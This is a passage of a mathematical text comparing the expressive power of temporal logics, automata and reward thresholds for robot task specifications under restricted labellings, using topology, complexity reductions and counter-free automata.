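In practice designers mostly work somewhere between these cases. They know the task when they choose the labels, but have to choose from a limited stock, such as the events that the robot's sensors can detect. A comparison of languages should then include the stock. For a language F and a class C of labellings, let D(F, C) be the collection of all sets of trajectories that some formula of F picks out after some labelling in C:

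D(F, C) = { {τ : λ(τ) satisfies φ} : φ in F, λ in C }

Here τ is a trajectory and λ(τ) is its trace. A separation between languages A and B survives the class C if D(A, C) and D(B, C) differ. To show that B can still express something that A cannot, one must find a set in D(B, C) that is not in D(A, C). For requirements on whole systems, the members of D(A, C) and D(B, C) are sets of systems, and for rankings they are orderings of policies.

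If C contains a single labelling, this is the ordinary comparison. If C contains every labelling, the label p is available for every set of trajectories, and there is no separation between the languages. Between these extremes, enlarging the class can create a separation as well as remove one. For example, when every label is always true, LTL and finite automata are equally weak on infinite runs. They differ in expressive power once "coffee" is available, and are equal again when p is.

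Results that two languages are equally expressive, such as Kamp's theorem, hold whatever the labels mean. If A and B pick out the same sets of traces, they also pick out the same sets of trajectories after any labelling, so D(A, C) = D(B, C) for every C. Only differences in expressiveness, such as the one Wolper proved, may disappear under some labellings.

A convenient way to show that such a result still holds is to fix a base labelling β in C and prove that the weaker language A is closed under undoing the labellings in C. This means that every formula of A that uses labels from C has a counterpart in A that uses the base labels. Formally, for every φ in A and every λ in C, there is a φ′ in A such that, for every trajectory τ, β(τ) satisfies φ′ exactly when λ(τ) satisfies φ.

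Suppose that A has this property, and that with the base labels B can express some requirement R that A cannot. Then A cannot express R with any labelling in C either:

1. Assume that some φ in A expresses R with a labelling λ in C.
2. By closure, A has a formula φ′ that picks out the same trajectories with the base labels.
3. So φ′ expresses R with the base labels, which contradicts the assumption about A.

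Since β is in C, the set R belongs to D(B, C) but not to D(A, C), so the separation still holds. B does not need to be closed under any operation.

Suppose that LTL is the weaker language, "coffee" is the only base label, and C contains every labelling whose labels LTL can define from "coffee". These labels include "the robot gets coffee at the next step" and "the robot never gets coffee again". Replacing each new label in a formula with its definition undoes the labelling and gives a longer LTL formula in which only "coffee" appears. Wolper's separation therefore holds for all of C, even though some of the labels are about the future. Rabinovich uses the same fact in his proof of Kamp's theorem, where he names every temporal formula and treats the names as new propositions.

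The label "the number of the current step is even" cannot be replaced in this way, because LTL cannot define it. It is perhaps the simplest label that a small automaton can emit as the run goes on. With this label, LTL can express the corridor's requirement as G(even implies not coffee), so this particular difference between LTL and automata disappears.

Closure of this kind is a standard tool in the algebraic theory of automata, where a "language" means a set of words. Straubing and Weil (2015), in *Varieties*, explain a theorem of Eilenberg's about classes of regular languages, the ones finite automata can recognise. A class can be characterised by a certain kind of algebra exactly when it is closed under the operations "and", "or" and "not", under removing a fixed beginning or end, and under undoing any map that replaces each letter with a fixed word. A labelling of the current state is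 such a map, because it treats states as letters and replaces each with a single label set.

Some classes of languages are closed under undoing some maps but not others. One of Straubing and Weil's examples is the class of languages in which only the first letter of a word matters, which is exactly what formulas without temporal operators can express on traces. This class is closed under undoing maps that replace each letter by at least one letter. But if a map erases the letter c, undoing it turns "the first letter is a" into "the first letter other than c is a", which is not in the class. Labellings never erase a step, so formulas without temporal operators remain weaker than LTL when labels depend only on the current state, although the label p makes the two equal.

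The version of the condition that best fits such labels covers only maps that preserve word length. *Algebraic Characterizations of Classes of Regular Languages in DynFO* (2026) uses this weaker condition for a class of languages that simple logical rules can keep track of as the input changes. It shows that the class is closed under inverse images of length-preserving maps, but its argument does not extend to maps in general.

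### The same problem in complexity theory

Complexity theorists met another form of the difficulty that a label can encode the whole requirement. They compare problems by reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns each question of A into a question of B with the same answer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, so it is one of the hardest problems in the class.

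P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If reductions may also take polynomial time, every problem in P is complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in P, except the two trivial problems whose answer is always yes or always no. Any other problem B in P has at least one question y with the answer yes and one question n with the answer no. A reduction from any problem A in P to B can solve A directly, then output y if the answer is yes and n if it is no. This takes polynomial time because A is in P.

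Like p in the corridor, the reduction here works out the whole answer and leaves B with a question no harder than reading one bit. Dawar remarks in *Complexity Theory* that it makes little sense to speak of complete problems for P with reductions this strong.

The remedy was to weaken the reductions. A log-space reduction may use only working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, enough for a few counters and pointers. Under these reductions, completeness again distinguishes particular problems. One is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given logic circuit on given inputs. According to *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995), this is useful because the complete problems all appear hard to divide among many processors, and algorithm designers had failed to find fast parallel solutions for them.

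The closure condition has a counterpart here. If A reduces to B in logarithmic space and B can be solved in logarithmic space, then A can be too. Dawar concludes that if the circuit value problem can be solved in logarithmic space, so can every problem in P. This works because the reductions are no stronger than logarithmic space, the class being compared with P.

For smaller classes, even these reductions can be too strong. In *Rational Reductions and Regular Languages of Constant Circuit Complexity*, Göller and Manuel (2026) study how the number of gates a circuit needs to recognise a regular language depends on the length of the input. Some languages need only a constant number. To compare languages at this level, they allow a reduction only to replace each letter with a word of one fixed length, add fixed words at the beginning and end, and combine finitely many answers with "and", "or"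 and "not". They prove that these reductions preserve both upper and lower bounds on the number of gates, for a wide range of bounds including constants, logarithms and polynomials.

They also found that whether the closure condition holds can depend on how the circuit receives its input. Suppose that each letter is encoded as a block of bits of which exactly one is 1, and that the circuit has to reject any other input. Over the alphabet {a, b}, a constant number of gates is enough to recognise the words that consist only of b. The map that turns both letters into b sends every word over a and b into this language. But recognising the set of all words over a and b takes a number of gates that grows at least as fast as log n, because the circuit has to check every block. If the input is guaranteed to be well formed, the class of languages with constant-size circuits is closed under inverse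 images of such maps. Göller and Manuel adopt an equivalent input convention and prove that, under it, a regular language whose circuits grow more slowly than log n needs only a constant number of gates.

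## Labels determined by the past

Complexity theorists recovered their distinctions by weakening the reductions. For labels, the natural first restriction is to let each label depend only on the run so far, since no sensor can detect an event before it happens. This excludes the label p, "the requirement is met", at step 0 of an infinite run. It still lets a label depend on the history in any way, including ways that no computer could evaluate.

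### Non-anticipation as continuity

The history of a trajectory up to step t consists of its states from step 0 to step t and the actions between them. A labelling λ is non-anticipating if it meets this condition for all trajectories τ and τ′ and every step t:

If τ and τ′ have the same history up to step t, then λ(τ) and λ(τ′) have the same label set at step t.

A prefix-determined label is therefore a true-or-false function of finite histories. "The robot will reach the office" is not prefix-determined. At step 0, it has different truth values on the coffee run and on an endless shuttle between cells 0 and 1, even though both histories contain only cell 1.

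Counting shows that this restriction matters. The corridor has countably many finite histories, so it has as many prefix-determined labels as there are real numbers, but the previous count showed that it has more requirements than that. Any language with countably many formulas therefore still fails to express nearly all requirements on infinite runs, even if the designer chooses the labels last.

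Treating a labelling as a map from infinite sequences to infinite sequences helps show which requirements it can encode. Such a map is continuous if every finite part of the output depends only on some finite part of the input, a characterisation that Thomas (2003) derives from the usual definition in *Automata and Reactive Systems*. A non-anticipating labelling meets a stricter condition, because its first n label sets depend only on the first n steps of the trajectory. The states of a deterministic automaton depend on its input in the same way. Simonnet and Cagnard, in *Baire and automata*, treat such an automaton as a continuous function from input sequences to state sequences.

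### Requirements that a finite history can confirm or refute

A finite history confirms a requirement if every infinite continuation satisfies it, and refutes the requirement if none does. Topologists call a set of sequences open if each sequence in the set has a finite history that confirms membership. They call it closed if each sequence outside the set has a finite history that refutes membership. "The robot visits the coffee machine at least once" is open, and "the robot never visits the coffee machine" is closed.

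"The robot visits the coffee machine infinitely often" is neither open nor closed, because any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies the requirement or in a way that violates it. It is the intersection of the open sets "at least one visit", "at least two visits", and so on. An intersection of countably many open sets is called a G-delta set. The complement of a G-delta set is a union of countably many closed sets, called an F-sigma set. "Only finitely many visits" is an example of an F-sigma set.

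One prefix-determined label p is enough to express any set of these four kinds:

| Formula | Sets it can express | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | open | guarantee | at least one visit to the coffee machine |
| G p | closed | safety | no visits |
| GF p | G-delta | recurrence | infinitely many visits |
| FG p | F-sigma | persistence | only finitely many visits |

The label has to fit the set, and there is a recipe for each kind.

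- For an open set U, let p hold at step t if the history so far confirms U. By definition this happens on exactly the trajectories in U, so F p expresses U.
- For a closed set C, let p hold at step t if the history so far has at least one continuation in C. On a trajectory in C this is always true, because the trajectory itself is such a continuation. On any other trajectory some history refutes C, and p is false from then on. So G p expresses C.
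- For a G-delta set, the intersection of open sets U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, keep a counter k that starts at 0. At each step, check whether the history so far confirms Uₖ. If it does, p holds at that step and k goes up by one. Otherwise p is false and k stays the same. The label holds infinitely often exactly when every one of the open sets receives confirmation, so GF p expresses the intersection.
- For an F-sigma set, build the label for its complement, which is a G-delta set, and let p be the negation of that label.

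When labels are determined by the past, each of the four formulas can express only properties of one topological class. F p is open because once p has held, F p is true on every continuation. G p is closed because its complement, F(not p), is open. GF p is G-delta because it is the intersection, over all n, of the open sets "p holds at some step from n onwards". FG p is F-sigma because it is the complement of GF(not p).

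Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990) uses the names in the table, though "safety" goes back to Lamport (1977). The paper builds four requirements from an arbitrary set of finite sequences: all prefixes of a run belong to the set, at least one does, infinitely many do, or all but finitely many do. Such a set carries the same information as a prefix-determined label p, so these requirements are G p, F p, GF p and FG p, respectively.

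The recipe for G-delta sets gives a natural label in some unexpected cases. One is the requirement that the robot's stays at the coffee machine have no maximum length. Here Uₖ is "some stay lasts at least k + 1 steps", and the counter makes p true whenever the robot sets a new record for its longest stay. GF p then expresses the requirement, but no finite automaton that reads only "coffee" can recognise the runs that satisfy it. If one could, another finite automaton could recognise the runs that satisfy the requirement and also leave the machine infinitely often. According to Thomas, any non-empty set that a finite automaton recognises contains a sequence that ends in a repeating cycle. But a run that ends in a repeating cycle and leaves the machine infinitely often has a longest stay, so it violates the requirement.

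### LTL and automata express the same requirements

If the designer can use any finite number of prefix-determined labels, LTL and omega-regular automata can express exactly the same requirements, namely the Boolean combinations of G-delta sets. These are the sets formed from finitely many G-delta sets by union, intersection and complement.

With suitable labels, LTL can express any Boolean combination of G-delta sets L₁ to Lₙ. The recipe above gives labels p₁ to pₙ such that GF pᵢ expresses Lᵢ. Replacing each Lᵢ in the combination with GF pᵢ gives an LTL formula, and every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton.

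Automata that read prefix-determined labels also define only Boolean combinations of G-delta sets. By McNaughton's theorem, every omega-regular set has a deterministic Muller automaton, which accepts a sequence if the set of states it visits infinitely often is on a fixed list. Suppose such an automaton reads the labels. For each of its states q, let m_q be the label "the automaton is now in state q". The history determines the labels so far, and these determine the automaton's state, so m_q is also prefix-determined. Each formula GF m_q therefore defines a G-delta set. The automaton accepts if, for some set on the list, GF m_q is true for every q in the set and false for every other q, so the sequences it accepts form a Boolean combination of these G-delta sets.

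In the notation for restricted labels, D(LTL, C) = D(omega-regular automata, C) when C is the class of these labellings. This removes Wolper's separation and every other separation between the two languages on single infinite runs. The proof uses only GF, "and", "or" and "not", so this fragment matches all of LTL and QPTL, and most of LTL's syntax becomes redundant.

Limiting the designer to a single label r would not restore the differences between the languages, because r can encode the values of several other labels. Whenever pᵢ holds, the designer adds the number i to a queue. The designer sends each number i in the queue by making r true for i steps in a row and then false for one step, and keeps r false while the queue is empty. The queue may grow, but every number in it is eventually sent, so pᵢ holds infinitely often if and only if r has infinitely many runs of exactly i true steps.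 For i = 2, LTL can express this as GF(not r and next(r and next(r and next not r))).

Giving the automaton more memory does not help either. If a finite automaton with any type of storage, such as a counter, a stack or the tape of a Turing machine, is deterministic and accepts by a Muller list, the sequences it accepts form a Boolean combination of G-delta sets. *Borel ranks and Wadge degrees of context free ω-languages* (Finkel, 2007) states this result and credits it to Staiger and to Engelfriet and Hoogeboom's *X-automata on ω-words* (1993). The proof with m_q applies here too, because the history determines the machine's state however much storage it has, and the list refers to only finitely many states.

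Determinism is essential here, because a nondeterministic machine accepts if at least one of its possible runs succeeds, and which run succeeds may depend on input that has yet to arrive. This makes no difference for finite automata, by McNaughton's theorem, but it does for automata with a single counter. Finkel proves that nondeterministic one-counter automata accept sets at all the levels of complexity that nondeterministic Turing machines reach on infinite sequences. Some of these sets cannot be built from open sets by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. Therefore, whatever prefix-determined labels are added, LTL still cannot express some requirements that nondeterministic one-counter automata can.

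### Differences between "infinitely often" and "only finitely often"

The four formula types in the table remain different from one another, however cleverly the designer chooses p. Suppose that some prefix-determined label p made GF p equivalent to "the robot visits the coffee machine only finitely often". A trajectory that refutes this can be built step by step:

1. The robot shuttles between cells 1 and 2. If it did so forever, it would never visit the machine, so GF p would be true. Hence p holds at some step t₁.
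2. After t₁ the robot makes one trip to the machine and goes back to shuttling. If it shuttled forever, it would have made only one visit, so GF p would again be true. Hence p holds at some step t₂ after the visit.
3. The robot makes another trip, shuttles until p holds again, and continues in the same way without end.

The resulting trajectory visits the machine infinitely often, but p holds at t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, so GF p is true on it, which contradicts the assumption. The argument relies on non-anticipation when it changes the robot's moves after t₁. The history up to t₁ stays the same, so p keeps its value at t₁.

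Thomas proves the fact in this way for sequences of zeros and ones. Simonnet and Cagnard derive it from a theorem of Baire's, which implies that a countable set in a space like this one is not G-delta if every finite sequence has a continuation in the set. The sequences with only finitely many ones form such a set.

The same construction leads to Landweber's theorem (1969), which characterises the omega-regular requirements that deterministic Büchi automata can recognise. A deterministic Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if its run visits some accepting state infinitely often. A loop of a deterministic Muller automaton is the set of states that some run visits infinitely often. A deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise the same sequences as the Muller automaton exactly when every loop that contains an accepting loop is itself accepting.

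If the condition holds, a Büchi automaton can collect the states that the Muller automaton visits until the collection contains an accepting loop, then signal success and start a new collection. If it signals infinitely often, the states that the Muller automaton visits infinitely often include an accepting loop, so by the condition they form an accepting loop.

Now suppose the condition fails, so that an accepting loop S lies inside a larger, rejecting loop S′. Then no prefix-determined p can make GF p express the requirement. If one did, a run circling in S would eventually reach a point where p holds, because staying in S forever would be acceptable. The run could then visit all of S′, return to S, and circle there until p holds again. If it repeats this forever, p holds infinitely often, but the Muller automaton rejects the run.

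The coffee machine example needs only two automaton states, "at the machine" and "elsewhere". The requirement "only finitely many visits" accepts the loop {elsewhere} but rejects the larger loop that contains both states, so it fails Landweber's condition. The requirement "infinitely many visits" accepts both {at the machine} and the larger loop, so it satisfies the condition.

A deterministic Büchi automaton that reads prefix-determined labels expresses a requirement GF p, where p means "the automaton is in an accepting state". If that requirement is omega-regular over the trajectory's states and actions, it meets Landweber's condition, so a deterministic Büchi automaton could recognise it from the states and actions alone. Labels of the past let these automata express new requirements, such as the one about ever longer stays, but no new omega-regular ones. The separation between deterministic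 Büchi automata and LTL therefore still holds in full. LTL does gain omega-regular requirements from labels of the past, including the one about even steps.

### Discounted and average reward

Rewards can also define requirements on single runs, by setting a threshold that the run's total or average reward must meet. The requirement "discounted reward at least c" is at the lowest level of the hierarchy. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. After t moves, future rewards can add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to the total. If the total for the whole run is below c, this bound eventually becomes smaller than the shortfall, and the history then shows that the run violates the requirement. So the requirement is closed, and G p expresses it if p means "the reward so far plus γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at least c".

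With a reward of 1 for each arrival or stay at the coffee machine, γ = 0.9 and c = 5, the reward still to come after t moves is at most 10 × 0.9ᵗ. A robot that always goes right collects nothing, and after seven moves it can still collect at most 4.8. This is less than c, so the history up to that point refutes the requirement. The robot that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 collects a total of about 5.3, so no history of its run refutes the requirement.

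Average reward behaves differently because no finite part of a run has a lasting influence on it. The average over the first t moves may also never settle, for example if the robot alternates between ever longer stays at the machine and ever longer absences. Such a run has a lower limit and an upper limit. The lower limit is the highest value v such that, for every ε > 0, the average eventually stays above v − ε. The upper limit is the highest v such that, for every ε > 0, the average is above v − ε infinitely often.

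Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, write two of the resulting requirements as unions and intersections. "Lower limit above c" means that for some m the average eventually stays at or above c + 1/m, so it is F-sigma. "Upper limit at least c" means that for every m the average is at or above c − 1/m infinitely often, so it is G-delta. Each therefore needs only one prefix-determined label.

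"Lower limit at least c" lies higher in the Borel hierarchy than "lower limit above c". It requires that, for every m, the average eventually stays at or above c − 1/m. Each value of m gives an F-sigma set, so the whole requirement is a countable intersection of F-sigma sets, called an F-sigma-delta set. *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (2013) places statements about lower limits at this level, which logicians write Π⁰₃.

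An upper bound of this kind does not show that the requirement needs the third level. To show that it does, let A be the requirement that the lower limit of the fraction of moves ending at the coffee machine is at least ½. The following argument shows that A is at least as complex as every F-sigma-delta set.

Take any F-sigma-delta set L of infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and write it as the intersection of F-sigma sets L₃, L₄, L₅ and so on. By the recipe for F-sigma sets, each Lₘ has a prefix-determined label qₘ that holds only finitely often on the sequences in Lₘ and infinitely often on all others. Now let the robot go to the coffee machine and read a sequence x one entry at a time:

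1. After reading entry n, it lists the numbers m from 3 to n for which qₘ holds.
2. For each m on the list, it leaves the machine and stays away until its average has fallen to ½ − 1/m, then returns and stays until the average is back to at least ½.
3. If the list is empty, it stays at the machine for one more move. Then it reads the next entry.

If x is in L, each m causes only finitely many absences. So for any ε > 0, only finitely many absences push the average below ½ − ε, apart from the effect of an extra move on the way back, which tends to zero as the run gets longer. The lower limit is therefore at least ½. If x is not in L, some qₘ holds infinitely often, so the average falls to ½ − 1/m infinitely often and the lower limit is below ½. The robot's trajectory therefore meets A exactly when x is in L.

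Each part of the trajectory depends on only finitely many entries of x, so the map from x to the trajectory is continuous. Preimages of open sets under a continuous map are open, so preimages of Boolean combinations of G-delta sets are also Boolean combinations of G-delta sets. If A were such a combination, every F-sigma-delta set L would be one too, and would therefore have an F-sigma-delta complement. But Finkel and Lecomte (2020) recall in *Descriptive Set Theory and ω-Powers of Finitary Languages* that the Borel hierarchy is strict at every level, so some F-sigma-delta sets do not have an F-sigma-delta complement. Therefore A is not a Boolean combination of G-delta sets, and no LTL formula or omega-regular automaton can express it with finitely many prefix-determined labels.

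Infinitely many labels would be enough, one for each m, but no single formula can mention them all.

If rewards may depend on the history too, the same construction works with a reward of 1 or 0 in place of a move to or away from the machine. The trajectory does not wait while the average recovers, so pending drops have to go into a queue. "Lower limit at least c" then expresses every F-sigma-delta set, including everything that LTL can express with labels of the past. Similar constructions work for the other thresholds:

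| Requirement on the rewards of one run | Sets it can express |
|---|---|
| discounted reward at least c | closed |
| discounted reward above c | open |
| lower limit of the average above c | F-sigma |
| upper limit of the average at least c | G-delta |
| lower limit of the average at least c | F-sigma-delta |
| upper limit of the average above c | complements of F-sigma-delta sets |

For a closed set, for example, the reward can be 1 whenever the set's label p holds, and the threshold can be the highest possible discounted total, which a run reaches only if p always holds. Whether a reward threshold is more or less expressive than LTL therefore depends on how rewards are combined and, for averages, even on whether the average must be at least the threshold or strictly above it.

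A requirement high in this hierarchy need not be hard to act on. *A positional Π^0_3-complete objective* (Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove, 2024) studies a requirement on the running total of rewards that is as complex as any F-sigma-delta set. In a two-player game on a graph of any size, if the player trying to meet the requirement can win, they can do so by choosing each move from the current position alone. This holds even though no LTL formula over finitely many labels of the past can express the requirement.

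### Episodes that end

All these distinctions depend on infinite runs. If every episode ends, and the history shows when it has ended, we can use the label q from the earlier argument, which holds at the last step if the complete episode is acceptable. F q then expresses any requirement. In topological terms, the last step either confirms or refutes the requirement, so every set of episodes is both open and closed, and the hierarchy has only one level.

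With prefix-determined labels, the collapse requires a slightly more expressive language. With the label p, a formula only had to check step 0, so propositional logic was enough. A prefix-determined label at step 0 depends only on the starting state, so the language must also be able to express "eventually", as LTLf, reward machines and finite automata can.

Taken literally, "every episode ends" implies a common limit on the length of all episodes in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Without such a limit, there would be arbitrarily long unfinished histories, and one could build an endless run by always choosing a next step from which arbitrarily long unfinished histories are still possible. The corridor has no such limit if the episode ends only when the robot reaches the office, because the robot can shuttle between cells 0 and 1 forever. That run has probability zero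 under many policies, but it still counts as possible unless the comparison ignores events of probability zero.

The differences between levels matter again only when the requirement accepts some endless runs and rejects others. If it rejects all endless runs, F q still expresses the requirement. If it accepts them all, G(not q′) does, where q′ holds at the last step of an unacceptable episode.

### Looking ahead

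Designers sometimes want labels that depend on the near future, for example "the robot reaches the office within the next three steps". If a label a depends on the trajectory up to k steps ahead, let a′ be a delayed by k steps, so that its value at step t is the value of a at step t − k. Then a′ is prefix-determined. The delay does not affect whether a label holds infinitely often or from some step onwards, so GF a′ and FG a′ are equivalent to GF a and FG a. Setting the first k values of a′ to "true" preserves "always", and setting them to "false" preserves "eventually". All the results above therefore still hold when labels use any fixed amount of lookahead.

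The labelling is still continuous if some finite part of each trajectory determines the label's value at each step, even if the length of that part varies. When there are finitely many states and actions, one length is enough for all trajectories. Thomas proves the corresponding fact about sets, that those both open and closed are the "bounded specifications", which a prefix of predefined length can decide.

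A label that depends on the unbounded future can remove a separation that holds for all labels determined by the past. Let v be the label "the robot never goes to the coffee machine again". No finite history can establish v, since the robot can always go back. GF v expresses "only finitely many visits", which GF p cannot express for any prefix-determined p. So v removes the separation between deterministic Büchi automata and LTL for this requirement. Adding v to "coffee" does not affect Wolper's separation, since LTL can already define v. If labels may depend on the future without restriction, one label can again encode the whole requirement, and every separation between languages over sets of trajectories disappears.

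## Labels without memory, with finite memory and with a clock

When every episode ends, labels that depend on the whole past make LTLf, finite automata and reward machines equally expressive. But a label may need to remember far less than the whole past to remove a particular separation between languages. One bit of memory can be enough to remove the standard separation on finite traces, between LTLf and finite automata, although some labels that need unlimited memory do not remove it.

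### An even number of deliveries

Suppose the robot in the corridor carries letters and delivers one each time it moves from cell 2 into the office. The label "delivery" holds on exactly those moves. The requirement is that the robot has made an even number of deliveries when the episode ends.

A finite automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to check whether the number of deliveries is even. It starts in "even", switches on every delivery, and accepts if it ends in "even". A reward machine can do the same if we mark some of its states as accepting and check whether it ends in one of them.

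Finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages, the sets of words that regular expressions describe. A regular expression combines finite sets of words by union, concatenation and the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. *How to prove that a language is regular or star-free?* (Pin, 2019) defines the star-free languages in the same way, but with complement in place of the star. Some languages that we would naturally write with a star are star-free. For example, (ab)* contains exactly the words that do not begin with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb, and complement can express all of these conditions. However, (aa)* is regular but not star-free. The difference can be hard to see from the expression alone. For instance, (ab + ba)* is star-free, but (a + bab)* is not, because it contains the word that repeats ab n times exactly when n is even.

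*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, explains that LTLf can express exactly the star-free languages. Their examples of regular requirements that LTLf cannot express include "the trace has even length" and the requirement that two conditions ψ and φ alternate, starting with ψ and ending with φ. LTLf cannot express the second only because ψ and φ may hold at the same time. If both hold at every step, the requirement is just that the length is even, but if they exclude each other, it is the star-free language (ab)*. De Giacomo and Vardi cover the remaining regular requirements by changing the language to allow regular expressions inside formulas. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied stays in the same complexity class as for LTLf.

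LTLf can express a regular language exactly when the smallest automaton for that language has no counter. Wilke (1999), in *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties*, defines a counter as a list of two or more distinct states for which some word u takes the automaton from each state to the next and from the last back to the first. In the delivery automaton, one delivery leads from "even" to "odd" and another leads back, so these two states form a counter. The test has to use the smallest automaton because a larger one may contain an unnecessary counter, for example if it tracks "even" and "odd" but accepts in both.

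The harder half of this theorem is that every counter-free automaton has an equivalent formula. Wilke's proof is an induction on the number of states and the number of letters:

- If every letter permutes the states, each letter must leave every state where it is, since any other permutation would contain a counter. The automaton then never moves, and the formula is trivial.
- Otherwise some letter b merges states, so that after any b the automaton is in a smaller set of states. Cut the word at each b. The stretches between the cuts use one letter fewer. If we treat each stretch as a single new letter, the automaton that moves from one cut to the next has fewer states. The induction provides formulas for both, and Wilke shows how to combine them.

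### Labels that depend only on the current move

Counter-freeness settles the case of memoryless labels. If the smallest automaton for an LTLf formula has N states, then reading a word u repeatedly must bring it into a cycle of states after at most N repetitions. The cycle has length one, because a longer one would be a counter, so further copies of u leave the state unchanged. Therefore, for any n ≥ N, the formula has the same value on a trace with n copies of u in a row and on the same trace with n + 1 copies.

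Suppose the robot enters the office and then makes n round trips to cell 2 and back, each of which adds one delivery. Every round trip consists of the same two moves, so a memoryless labelling gives each one the same two label sets, whatever the labels mean. For any given LTLf formula, if n is large enough, the formula cannot distinguish n round trips from n + 1, although exactly one of the two delivery totals is even. The separation therefore holds with memoryless labels in any environment where the robot can repeat a loop that adds an odd number of deliveries.

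The argument doesn't depend on the environment being finite, so it also covers labels on continuous states. Krug and Neider use an office whose positions are pairs of real numbers, and replace the labels of their reward machines with guards, which are arithmetic conditions on the current state and therefore memoryless labels. A temporal formula that used these guards as propositions would still be unable to count deliveries modulo two.

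As before, the result depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes a bit for the parity of deliveries, a memoryless label can use that bit.

### Two labels with one bit of memory each

A label with two states of memory is enough to remove this example. Let "even" be true when the number of deliveries so far is even:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
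| delivery | false | false | true | false | true |
| even | true | true | false | false | true |

The LTLf formula F(even and last) now expresses the requirement. Here "last" abbreviates "not next true", which holds only at the last step.

One bit of memory does not always help, however. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, discusses the requirement that a passenger buy a new ticket before every bus ride. The label "the passenger has an unused ticket" also needs two states of memory, since buying a ticket switches it on and taking the bus switches it off. But no sequence of events exchanges the two states, because the most recent purchase or ride determines the label, whatever its value was before. Its automaton is therefore counter-free.

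Labels from counter-free automata leave the separation intact, no matter how many states those automata have. To see why, let A be a counter-free automaton that produces the labels, and let B be the counter-free automaton of an LTLf formula that reads them. Running B on the output of A gives one combined automaton, whose states are pairs (p, q) of a state of B and a state of A. Suppose that it had a counter for some word u:

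1. As the combined automaton goes round the counter, the states of A also go round a cycle under u. Since A is counter-free, this cycle has length one, so A is in the same state q every time.
2. A therefore produces the same labels w each time it reads u.
3. The pairs in the counter are distinct but share q, so their first entries are distinct. They go round a cycle as B reads w, which makes them a counter in B. But B has none.

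So the combined automaton is counter-free. Merging equivalent states cannot create a counter, so the smallest automaton for the requirement is also counter-free. LTLf could therefore have expressed the requirement with the original labels. This is the closure condition from the general test for restricted labels. "An even number of deliveries" fails that condition, so LTLf still cannot express it with these labels.

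These labels are the ones that temporal formulas about the past can define. For example, "the passenger has an unused ticket" means "there has been no ride since a purchase". De Giacomo and colleagues show that LTLf with only past operators is exactly as expressive as LTLf, although the best known translation between them can make a formula triply exponentially longer. Allowing past and future operators together adds no expressive power either. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) restates the classical result that formulas with both "since" and "until" define exactly the star-free languages.

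Even a label that counts helps only with some requirements. LTLf cannot express "the number of deliveries is divisible by three" with any number of labels if each has its own two-state automaton that reads the robot's moves. A round trip can act on two states in only three ways: it leaves both in place, exchanges them, or sends both to the same state. After the first round trip, two more always return every automaton to the state it was in. The labels therefore repeat every two round trips, and no formula can distinguish n round trips from n + 2 once n is large enough for that formula. A formula for divisibility by three would have to distinguish them for arbitrarily large n.

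The same reasoning applies to counting modulo any m. If repeated round trips take the label automata through cycles whose lengths all divide k, LTLf can express "the number of deliveries is divisible by m" only if m divides k.

### Moving an automaton into the labels

If labels may use any finite amount of memory, LTLf can express every regular requirement. The labelling can include a finite automaton for the requirement and make the label "acc" true exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state. The formula is then just F(acc and last).

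Reward machines allow the same move. Pin (2006), in *A tutorial on sequential functions*, uses a device that outputs, at each step, the automaton's current state together with the letter it is about to read. Applied to the machine for "coffee, then office", it turns the coffee run into

(u0, ∅), (u0, {coffee}), (u1, ∅), (u1, ∅), (u1, {office}).

A one-state reward machine can read these pairs and give a reward of 1 for (u1, {office}) and 0 for everything else. The same works for any reward machine, since a one-state machine can look up the reward for each pair. Counting the states of a reward machine therefore doesn't measure how much memory a task needs unless we also count the memory in its labels.

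The memory can also move in the opposite direction. Suppose that a labelling has state q, reads the letter a and outputs the label set q∗a, while an automaton in state p reads this output. Pin's tutorial combines the two into one automaton with the transition

(p, q) → (p after reading q∗a, q after reading a).

An automaton with n states and a labelling with k states can be combined into a single automaton with at most nk states. Finite-memory labels therefore do not increase what finite automata can express. When such labels are available to both LTLf and finite automata, each can express exactly the regular requirements.

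### Labels that read a counter

Suppose a robot at a library desk handles one loan or one return at each step, and an episode is acceptable if it contains as many returns as loans. No finite automaton can recognise these episodes. An automaton with k states must be in the same state after i loans as after j loans, for two different numbers i and j between 0 and k. If i returns follow, it either accepts both episodes or rejects both, although only the one with i loans is acceptable.

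Finite-memory labels do not help, since a finite automaton that reads them is equivalent to a larger finite automaton that reads the loans and returns directly. A single label with a counter does help. The counter goes up with each loan and down with each return, and the label "balanced" is true when it stands at zero. F(balanced and last) then expresses the requirement in LTLf. (This counter is a whole number that can grow without limit, unlike Wilke's, which is a cycle of states.)

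A label that depends only on the past lets finite automata express new requirements exactly when computing the label takes more than finite memory. Let p be such a label, over a finite set of possible moves, and let P be the set of histories at whose last step p is true. If P is regular, a finite automaton that recognises P can produce the label, so the label adds no expressive power. If P is not regular, the formula F(p and last) expresses P, which no finite automaton could express without the label.

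In *A Characterization of Machine Mappings* (1966), Ginsburg and Rose proved a more general theorem about machines that may output several letters at a step, or none. As Pin's tutorial states it, a finite machine of this kind can compute a function exactly when the function meets three conditions: it preserves prefixes, it maps words that differ only near the end to words that differ only near the end, and the inverse image of every regular language is regular. A labelling of the past outputs one label set per step, so it always meets the first two conditions and only the third needs checking.

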